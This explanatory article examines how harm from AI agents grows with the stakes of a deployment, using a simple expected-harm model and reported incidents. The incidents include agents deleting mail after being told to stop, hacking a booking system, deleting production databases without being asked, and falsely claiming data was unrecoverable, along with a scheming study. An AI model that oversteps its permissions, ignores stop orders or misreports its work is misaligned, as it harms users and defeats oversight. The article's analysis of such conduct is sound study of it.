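# How the harm from misaligned AI agents grows with the stakes of their deployment

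## Why the same mistake can cost nothing or a great deal

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages, buying things or moving a vehicle. A person decides whether to act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that makes a mistake has often already acted on it. An *unintended action* is one that the agent's user or deployer (the person or company that set it to work) did not want. Such actions are one of the main concerns behind research on *misalignment*, the mismatch between what an agent pursues and what its users or developers intend. The harm they do depends partly on the agent and partly on where it is working and what it can affect there. The same mistake can waste a few minutes in one setting and kill someone in another.

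In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, had an agent go through her email. The agent ran on her own Mac mini under OpenClaw, a program for autonomous agents. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which Yue typed "Do not do that" at 6:01 in the evening and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, while the agent kept issuing commands. One command, which the agent had labelled a "nuclear option", was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer.

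*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The real inbox held much more text, more than the agent could work with at once. This triggered *compaction*, in which the software replaced earlier parts of the conversation with a shorter summary, and her instruction to wait was lost.

The harm from this mistake was fairly small, or could have been, because Yue's mail was in Gmail, which keeps messages in the trash for 30 days before deleting them permanently. If the same agent, with the same gap in its instructions, deleted a customer database that nobody had backed up, the loss would be permanent.

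### Where unintended actions come from

An agent can do something unwanted because it has a wrong goal, because it has a wrong belief, or because it disregards an instruction. ("Goal" and "belief" are shorthand for patterns in what the system does. The distinction does not depend on whether it has a mind.)

An agent with a wrong goal usually pursues something close to what its user wants, but not the same. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, one agent reportedly broke into the system and knocked another customer off a waiting list. If the user wanted a place in the class, but not at a stranger's expense, the agent had the wrong goal and pursued it competently.

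An agent with a wrong belief pursues the right goal but is mistaken about the facts. A user of Instinct, a personal assistant that people text on iMessage or WhatsApp, said he asked it to look up the cancellation terms for a flight and it cancelled the flight. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays his post, along with reports that the cancellation went through while the assistant was still trying to display the terms. The assistant seems to have been mistaken about what one of its steps would do, though a secondhand account isn't enough to confirm this.

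The clearest everyday case of a disregarded instruction comes from Matt Robb, a tech reviewer who let Meta's agent Muse deal with buyers for a used keyboard. By his account, as told in Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Muse accepted a lower price, gave a buyer his address and told the buyer Robb was home when he was not. Robb then told Muse to stop sharing the address, but when he tested the instruction with friends, Muse shared it again.

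Yue's case is harder to classify. At first, her instruction had dropped out of the text the agent was working from, so one could say it acted on a false belief about what she had allowed. But it then carried on even after she repeatedly told it to stop.

Why the agent deleted the mail matters little to the person who lost it, but it matters for preventing the next case. If an agent has a wrong belief, checking before it acts may correct that belief. Extra care does little for an agent with a wrong goal, because it will pursue that goal more carefully. Repeating an instruction is a weak remedy for an agent that loses or overrides instructions, and taking away its permission to delete is a stronger one.

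### Severity and reversibility

The *stakes* of a setting are how much loss a single action there can cause, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. *Severity* is how bad a harm is once it has happened, whether or not anyone can repair it.

Harms also differ in whether anyone can repair them. An action is *reversible* if someone can undo its effects in full, in time, and with acceptable effort and expense. It is *compensable* if nobody can undo it but somebody can make up for the loss, for example with money. It is *irreversible* if nobody can do either with acceptable effort and expense. (Researchers have more formal definitions, mostly based on whether the agent could return to the state it started from.) The *recovery window* is how long after an action someone can still undo its effects. For Yue's mail it was 30 days, after which the same deletion would be irreversible.

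Severity and reversibility are separate properties of a harm, though people tend to conflate them because the worst harms they can think of are both severe and permanent. If an agent takes a company's systems down for a week and engineers then restore everything from backups, the harm is severe but reversible for the systems and data, while the week's lost sales can only be compensated. A minor harm, on the other hand, can be irreversible. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an agent used by Shane Mac, a tech founder and investor, posted his personal bank balances and a breakdown of his spending under his name in his company's executive Slack channel. The agent offered to delete the post if it was still up, but deleting a message does not make colleagues forget what they have read. The harm was only embarrassment, but it became irreversible once the first colleague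 read the post.

| | Minor | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Mail in the trash, which the user finds within 30 days | A week-long outage that ends in full restoration |
| Compensable | A $200 fee for a restaurant booking the user never authorised | A burnt-down warehouse with good insurance |
| Irreversible | A bank balance in front of colleagues | A death |

The $200 fee is a real case, from another Instinct user. Almost any financial loss can be repaired if someone else agrees to cover it, and the fee is in the middle row on the assumption that someone will. That is less certain than it looks. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections for such purchases murky. Direct Message News gives two reasons: card companies' refund rules were written with human fraudsters in mind, and the law on when one party can bind another to a deal is based on the assumption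 that the party acting is a person or a corporation. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a scheme for purchases by agents, does create records of the information each participant received, which helps to establish what happened in a dispute. But as Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out, these records don't help a user whose agent bought something without approval.

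### A simple model of expected harm

A short formula holds most of these quantities together:

Expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × S

N is the number of actions the agent takes. The *propensity*, p, is how often it takes a given kind of unintended action when it has the opportunity. The chance that someone stops or undoes such an action in time is c, so 1 − c is the chance that no one does. S is the loss in that case.

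Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions, with a propensity of 0.1% and checks that catch 90% of its mistakes in time. On average it makes ten mistakes, and one gets past the checks. If the agent orders office supplies and S is $100, the expected harm is $100 for the whole run, or one cent per action. If it moves a firm's money and S is $10 million, the expected harm is $10 million, or $1,000 per action. The agent makes mistakes at the same rate in both settings. If each action also saves five dollars' worth of someone's time, the run saves $50,000, which is far more than the expected harm from ordering supplies but far less than the expected harm from moving money.

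Getting the expensive setting back down to $100 would require cutting the rate of uncaught mistakes by a factor of 100,000. If the checks still catch 90% of mistakes, the propensity has to drop from one in a thousand to one in a hundred million. If the propensity stays the same, the checks have to catch 99.9999% of mistakes. Neither figure is easy to reach, and the first is hard even to confirm, because a tester would need about 300 million actions without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a hundred million.

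For c to be high, someone has to notice the mistake, have a way to stop or undo it, and do so within the recovery window. Yue noticed within a minute or so but could not stop the agent from where she was, though the trash folder gave her another chance to undo the mistake. For a message that colleagues read straight away, c is close to zero unless the message is checked before it goes out.

### When one loss ends everything

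Expected harm is an average over many runs, and individual runs often differ from it. In the example, the expected number of uncaught mistakes is one. If the mistakes are independent, about 37% of runs contain none, another 37% contain exactly one, and 26% contain two or more. When each mistake loses $100, this variation hardly matters, because good and bad runs even out over time. But if the first loss puts the company out of business, there are no later runs to offset it.

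For a loss of that kind the useful quantity is the chance of still being there. If each action carries a fatal chance q, the chance of surviving one action is 1 − q, and the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times:

Survival after n actions = (1 − q)^n

A risk that looks negligible on any given day becomes close to certain if taken often enough. If q is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, the chance of surviving 1,000 actions is about 90%. It falls to about 37% after 10,000 actions and to under 1% after 50,000.

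An average can mislead in this situation. Suppose 1,000 firms are each worth $10 million, and each has an agent that earns $5,000 per action but has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of wiping out the firm every time it acts. After 10,000 actions, about 368 firms are left, each worth $60 million. The average value across all 1,000 has more than doubled, to about $22 million, so an investor with a small share of every firm has gained, even though someone who owned a single firm has probably lost it.

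The same arithmetic applies within a single task, where a failure loses only that task. Shyamal Anadkat, a former applied AI engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step "becomes chaotic over a 20-step autonomous workflow". If every step has to go right, the chance of success is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

The survival formula assumes that each action succeeds or fails independently. Software failures often aren't independent, because a fault can have no effect for years and then affect every action at once. The repeated errors can then cause damage within minutes.

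### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, an ordinary trading program with no AI in it nearly destroyed Knight Capital in 45 minutes. Knight was a New Jersey stockbroking and trading firm that generally handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the best account of how this happened.

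The program was a router. It took a customer's order, the "parent", and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, had once counted the shares traded so that it would stop once the order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it. In late July 2012, Knight installed new router code, which reused the switch that had formerly turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked his work.

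When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the switch turned on Power Peg on the eighth server. With no counter in place, that server kept sending child orders for each parent order, however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but the information never reached the router. Of the three sources of unintended action, this most resembles a wrong belief, though a router has no beliefs in any interesting sense. The program worked properly, but on the false premise that the orders were incomplete.

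Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, at roughly 1,500 a second, in 154 stocks and for over 397 million shares. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of stock it did not have, and it lost over $460 million getting out of these positions. The average loss was about $115 per trade, close to the cheap setting in the model. One such mistake on its own would have gone unnoticed. The SEC wrote that the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

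From about 8:01 that morning, before trading opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Staff did not generally read messages of that type. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could halt the orders. Its main monitoring tool relied on a person watching the screen and knowing the limits. When engineers stepped in, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which turned on Power Peg there as well. In the model's terms, c was close to zero for 45 minutes, and the attempted repair raised the number of unintended actions.

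Exchanges can cancel trades after they are made, so all 4 million were technically reversible. But the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six securities. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* lists them with the price limits for each. For the security with the symbol WZE, for example, only trades at $4.68 or more qualified. Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* reports that, in general, the price had to be at least 30% above or below the opening price. That matches rules the SEC (2010) had approved after an earlier market crash. Where no circuit breaker (an automatic pause in trading) applied, exchanges were to cancel trades 10% away from a reference price if an incident involved between five and 20 stocks. If it involved more, the threshold rose to 30%, so fewer of the trades could be cancelled.

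Knight asked the SEC for relief and did not get it. In an Associated Press report carried by Lincoln Daily News (2012), its chief executive, Tom Joyce, complained that this was an error "by any definition" and that he would have liked more flexibility. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, answered that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes across the market, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Her position was reasonable, because cancelling the trades would have moved the loss to the people on the other side, who had done nothing wrong. The trades were irreversible because of a rule about who should bear the loss, and the regulator could have chosen a different rule.

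So Knight bore the loss. Its shares fell 32% on the Wednesday and another 63% on the Thursday, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), a total fall of about three quarters. The losses took the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A group of other financial firms rescued it at $1.50 a share, and within a year it had merged with one of them. Knight had also had a software accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to make live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It could have absorbed a loss like that every few months for years. The loss on a single morning in August 2012 was about sixty times as large.

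### What the model takes for granted

The calculation with office supplies and the firm's money used a propensity of 0.1% for both, which reflects the model's main assumption that p does not depend on S. That assumption may well be false. An agent might take more care when it can tell that more is at stake. If its propensity fell a hundredfold between the $100 setting and the $10 million one, the expected harm would rise from $100 to $100,000 instead of $10 million, which is still a thousandfold increase. The propensity could also rise with the stakes. Yue's agent behaved for weeks in the test inbox and failed in the real one because it was bigger. Researchers have begun to run experiments on which way p moves, and until their results come in, a constant p is only a starting point for the arithmetic.

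## What agents can affect today and how much harm has been recorded

The most harm an agent can do in one action depends on what it can access. In early 2026, most agents worked on software, where people can usually undo a mistake, and most recorded harm was small. But developers were giving agents access to more and more things, including money.

### What agents did on Anthropic's platform

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models through an API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the API in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message.

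Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the calls, so Claude scored them. It rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, where 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences and 10 meant it could do substantial harm. It rated autonomy on the same scale, from low for agents that followed explicit human instructions to high for those that worked independently. Claude had no fixed criteria for each number, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any single one. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

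| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Looking up patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

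Some of this activity was probably not real. Anthropic thinks many of the apparent thefts were security tests, and it could not tell whether anyone carried out the trades. The averages also understate the worst cases. A risk of 2.2 may be fair for a typical cryptocurrency trade, but it is too low for one in which an agent gives away everything in the wallet.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a person must approve certain actions. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

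The 0.8% is somewhat reassuring, and most of these irreversible actions were probably not dangerous, since most emails to customers do no harm. But 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 calls. If people were absent from those as often as from the rest, about 2,200 went ahead with nobody involved. If a company's agents made 100,000 calls a day, the same 0.8% rate would mean about 290,000 irreversible actions a year. With a propensity of 0.1%, as in the earlier example, about 290 of those would be unintended.

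The share of calls that are irreversible also differs from the share of tasks that include one. If each task takes 100 calls and irreversible calls occur at random, 55% of tasks contain at least one. The real distribution is surely less even, since an agent that edits code may never take an irreversible action, while one that answers customers takes them often.

People were less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. It suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. A complex task isn't necessarily a high-stakes one, though, since writing a compiler is fairly harmless and a one-line command can delete a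 database.

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports the second explanation. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That works well for code, because the user can still reverse a bad edit, but badly for payments and messages, which may already have been sent when the user notices a problem.

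These figures have two main problems. First, Claude made the classifications and mostly had to guess from context. Manual checks showed that it was nearly always right when it found no human involvement but sometimes saw a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, a customer's staff might also review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Second, Anthropic had to judge each call separately. Claude could see the instructions and conversation that came before a call, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link a customer's calls into a whole session. This makes reversibility especially hard to judge, because an agent might delete a file and then its backup, and each deletion could look reversible on its own.

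### The tools that developers give to agents

Anthropic's data covers one company's models. For a wider view, Merlin Stein, of Oxford University and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, collected 177,436 tools for AI agents in *How are AI agents used?* (2026). The tools were created between November 2024 and February 2026, and developers had published them online for anyone to use. All of them used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common standard for connecting agents to other software.

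Stein had a Claude model sort the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Stein estimated the stakes by matching each tool to a task and then to an occupation in O\*NET, a database run by the US Department of Labor. O\*NET surveys workers on how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money, and turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Stein counted occupations scoring below 50 as low-stakes and those scoring above 75 as high-stakes.

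Most action tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Tools for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones were fairly rare. Finance was the exception, with far more action tools than expected for its stakes. In January 2025 Stein found 47 public MCP servers (packages of tools) that could make payments, and by February 2026 there were 1,578.

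Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. Total downloads also grew, from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so even a constant share would have meant far more agents that could change things. Most of the shift came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

The measure of stakes works worst for general-purpose tools. An agent that can click any button on a screen can use the same tool to look up a train time or empty a bank account. Stein acknowledges that counting tools can't show what agents do with the general-purpose ones. The score for an occupation can also overstate the stakes. Medicine is a high-stakes field, but the medical tools in the collection did things like processing images and did not prescribe drugs.

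Downloads are also a rough guide to use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server, though some developers download a tool and try it only once. Software tools accounted for about 90% of downloads, compared with nearly half of use in Anthropic's data, probably because the download sites are ones that programmers use. The 65% therefore shows that developers increasingly want agents that can act, but it doesn't measure how much of what agents do changes the outside world. The collection also leaves out companies' private tools, so it is a lower bound on what agents can reach.

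### Incidents that users reported

Neither of these studies counted harm. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, tried to find it by searching the social network X. The researchers looked for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted related behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

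The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI and some kind of trouble and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model filtered these down to 183,420, and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 posts scored at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents. One of these appears to be the deletion of Yue's email.

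Most of the 698 are weak cases. 516 of them scored exactly 5, meaning the evidence was partial or somewhat doubtful, or the behaviour was minor. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Other agents in the collection destroyed years of work but scored lower, because the scale measures how strong the evidence of scheming is, and agents can do more damage through clumsiness than through scheming.

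The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more complaints alone do not explain the increase, but people may have been using agents more. OpenClaw and several more capable models came out during these months. According to a later Anthropic report with data up to April 2026, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

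In terms of the earlier model, the count of incidents depends on N and p, and also on the chance that someone posts about the result, so it can rise fivefold without any change in p. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that to estimate the propensity to scheme, they would need to know how often a model could have schemed and did not, which they can't learn from posts on X.

The think tank has kept counting incidents through its Loss of Control Observatory. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives its figures as 158 incidents in June and 306 in July. Headlines such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) followed. But July's rate of 9.9 incidents a day was about the same as in the earlier study, which counted 319 over 32 days, or 10.0 a day. DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a machine-written summary, gives 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August,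 which would be a narrow record. If the observatory has not changed its methods, reports rose fivefold over the winter, had fallen by about half by June and then recovered. That pattern is hard to reconcile with a steady rise in propensity or any other cause.

By August 2026 the observatory had recorded more than 1,600 incidents that year. Eastern Eye reports that the observatory thinks this is an undercount, because an incident is recorded only if someone notices it, realises that it matters and posts about it on X. Most of the posts came from software developers.

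Other counts differ widely. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports, added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which their models had behaved in unexpected ways. These episodes need not have harmed anyone. The range mostly reflects who is looking and what they count, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of how much damage agents are doing.

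### How bad the harm was

Most of the harms that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found were limited, minor or easy to recover from. They attribute this to the fact that agents handling code and data usually work where there are backups and version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. The exceptions included some deleted databases and drives and a long outage at Amazon's cloud business.

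This explanation is plausible, but the way the incidents were collected would produce much the same result by itself. Programmers post about programming accidents, while hospital or bank staff who saw an agent make a serious mistake might not be allowed to post a screenshot.

In the most serious case in the study, a lawsuit alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged a user's paranoid delusions and that this contributed to a murder-suicide. If the allegation is true, the chatbot contributed to the deaths through conversation alone. Restricting an agent's tools limits what it can do directly, but not what a person might do after talking to it.

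The study's main example of financial harm is an agent called Lobstar Wilde. On 20 February 2026 its creator, Nik Pash, gave it a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL, an account on X and the task of turning the money into $1 million, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Strangers created a new token, LOBSTAR, in its honour, and the agent received about 5% of the supply as a gift. Then a user asked it for 4 SOL, worth about $300, to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent him all of its LOBSTAR tokens, more than 52 million.

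Shaffer Shane and colleagues value the transfer at about $270,000, while OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. Both are paper values, calculated by multiplying the market price by the number of tokens, and nobody could have sold so many at that price. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) reports that the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000. Other holders lost out too, at least for a while. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that the transfer caused the token's price to crash by 60%, although Whale Alert describes a later rise of about 32%. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain by a factor of several, even though every transaction is public.

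Accounts of the cause also differ. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the agent as a victim of manipulation. In DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, Pash says that a technical fault had reset the agent's session and that it lost track of how many tokens it held. Both could be true if the sad story persuaded the agent to send some tokens and the reset led it to send all of them by mistake. The loss would then be due largely to the agent's mistaken belief about its holdings.

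No bank can reverse a blockchain payment, so once the transfer went through, only the recipient could return the tokens. The recovery window was effectively zero, compared with 30 days for Yue's mail. A transfer limit that the wallet enforced and the agent could not change would have kept Lobstar Wilde's mistake small, whatever the agent believed.

### Plain error and wider access

Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that the worst harms they found may not have involved scheming. The agents behind the database deletions, the outage and the token transfer could have misread an instruction or failed to foresee what their actions would do. The researchers told Claude to assume an error when in doubt, but they admit that the distinction between an agent that follows instructions badly and one that pursues something else is unclear.

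Errors caused by a lack of ability should become rarer as models improve, but a tendency to get around restrictions may not, and a more capable agent would be better at it. The researchers suggest tracking whether the share of incidents that look strategic grows as models advance.

They also argue that today's mostly mild harms are a poor guide to the future, because agents with the same propensities will do much more damage once they have access to critical infrastructure, larger sums of money and physical equipment. In the earlier formula, p stays constant while S rises. The arithmetic is hard to fault, and if anything it understates the problem, because mistakes also become harder to undo. Suppose people catch or reverse 99% of an agent's mistakes in code but only half of its mistakes in payments. The share of mistakes that do lasting damage is then 50 times higher in payments, before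 counting any difference in the size of the loss.

The argument is weakest in assuming that everything else stays the same. A bank or a power company might require checks that a hobbyist with a crypto wallet would skip, and agents might behave differently in those settings. Researchers also disagree about how well minor incidents predict severe ones. The medical tools in Stein's collection process images and leave prescriptions to doctors, which suggests that some developers are being careful. The payment tools are less encouraging, since the number of servers offering them grew more than thirtyfold in 13 months.

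## Deleted databases and drives

The researchers who collected the 698 incidents say most of the harms were mild because of backups and version control. In several of the best-known deletions of 2025 and 2026, though, the backup people were counting on was lost along with the data. Most of these people still recovered their data, sometimes from a copy they hadn't known about. The harm depended a good deal on whether such a copy existed and how quickly someone found it.

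### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

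The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a test copy of the software where developers can try changes without affecting customers. Some login details did not match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a virtual disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do so it needed an API token, which works as a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses. He says he did not know that it could also delete data, and that Railway never warned him.

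The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The agent later said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. But the volume held the production database. Railway stored each volume's backups on the volume itself, so the command deleted them too. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

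The next morning, people turned up to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers were still paying for PocketOS but no longer had accounts in the restored database.

Crane announced on the Sunday that the missing data had been recovered, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. When Crane wrote his post, he had been waiting 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, but PocketOS was already running again on the three-month-old copy. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* is therefore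 misleading in recording a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The repair therefore took only half an hour, after most of two days spent finding out that it was possible. The deletion was reversible the whole time, but Crane didn't know that, and the Railway staff he dealt with apparently didn't either. Restoring the data couldn't undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

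### Two ways to delete the same volume

Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, the website where people manage their servers, but no time to undo one made through its API. Abdelwahab explains that customers' scripts had always relied on the API to carry out commands immediately. That is reasonable for a script, which repeats a command that a programmer chose in advance. But as Crane told Leib, "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop", and an agent using the same API chooses its commands as it goes along.

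The API was also dangerous without any agent. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer asked for help after using the same command (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Two volumes were in conflict and the database would not start, so the customer deleted one, but it was the wrong one. The post doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

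If Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, it should have had one for this customer too. The employee's reply does not mention them, and the thread closed automatically some weeks later. Perhaps the employee didn't know about the backups, or perhaps Railway reserved them for failures of its own equipment. Crane, however, had a post with more than 6.8 million views and the attention of the chief executive, which may well be why Crane got the data back and this customer did not.

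After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour window, as a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms. The change did not involve the model, so Claude Opus 4.6 was as likely to delete a volume as before (p in the earlier formula), but the owner now had two days to notice, which raised c.

A 48-hour window for undoing deletions can greatly reduce permanent losses. Suppose agents delete a live volume by mistake once in every 10,000 tasks, and the owner notices within 48 hours in 95% of cases. The window would reduce permanent losses from one per 10,000 tasks, with immediate deletion and no hidden copy, to one per 200,000. To get the same improvement from a better model, a company would need one that made the mistake a twentieth as often. Crane noticed his loss within about ten minutes, so the window could have let him undo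 it before any customer arrived to pick up a car.

The 95% figure is doubtful. A business that closes for the weekend might not discover a Friday afternoon deletion until Monday, after the 48-hour window has ended. The window also covers only the deletion of whole volumes. Some weeks after Railway's change, docrocket-mad reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a command run inside the database had deleted a company's bookings, customers and financial records. The volume was intact, and the accepted answer on the forum was that Railway could not reverse individual commands unless the customer had made backups. An agent with a database password could do the same damage despite the delay.

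### Four other deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was nine days into building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes, and by SaaStr's account had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the database, which held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The test and live versions of the app shared that database, though Lemkin had assumed they had separate ones.

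The agent then told him that he could not roll the database back because it had destroyed all earlier versions. This was false, and the rollback worked. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it reported the loss. If he had taken its word, he would have given up on data he could still recover, which shows how an agent that is wrong about the repair can do more damage than it did with the original mistake.

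Google's Antigravity, another coding tool, deleted a whole drive on 27 November 2025. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies the user as Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who wanted a program to sort his pictures by rating. The agent was trying to clear temporary files from the project's folder. According to AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE*, it ran the command "rmdir /s /q d:\", which tells Windows to delete everything on the D: drive without asking. A folder deleted with the mouse normally goes to the Recycle Bin, but the typed command skips the bin. Windows, like Railway, therefore offered a recovery window only for deletions made through the interface built for people, not the one agents use. Recovery software largely failed, but Tassos had most of the files on another drive.

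The case known as "terraform destroy" is more complicated. Terraform is a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure, and it keeps a *state file* listing everything it has built. The command "terraform destroy" removes everything on the list. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses. He was using Claude Code to set up a second website on the same infrastructure. Claude advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he overruled it to save money.

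Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* gives Grigorev's account of what followed. He was on a new laptop and had left the state file on the old one, so Terraform's list was empty and it began to build about a hundred components instead of five or six. He stopped it and asked Claude to delete the duplicates without touching production. Meanwhile, he copied over the real state file in a zip archive, and Claude unpacked it into its working folder. The list now contained the whole production system. Claude suggested "terraform destroy" as a quicker way to finish the cleanup, and Grigorev agreed.

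The command took down the course platform. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* puts the loss at 2.5 years of records, mostly student submissions. Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because he had nightly backups. But Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the database, deletes those backups along with the database. He paid for a better support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and learned that AWS keeps a hidden copy, which took 24 hours to restore.

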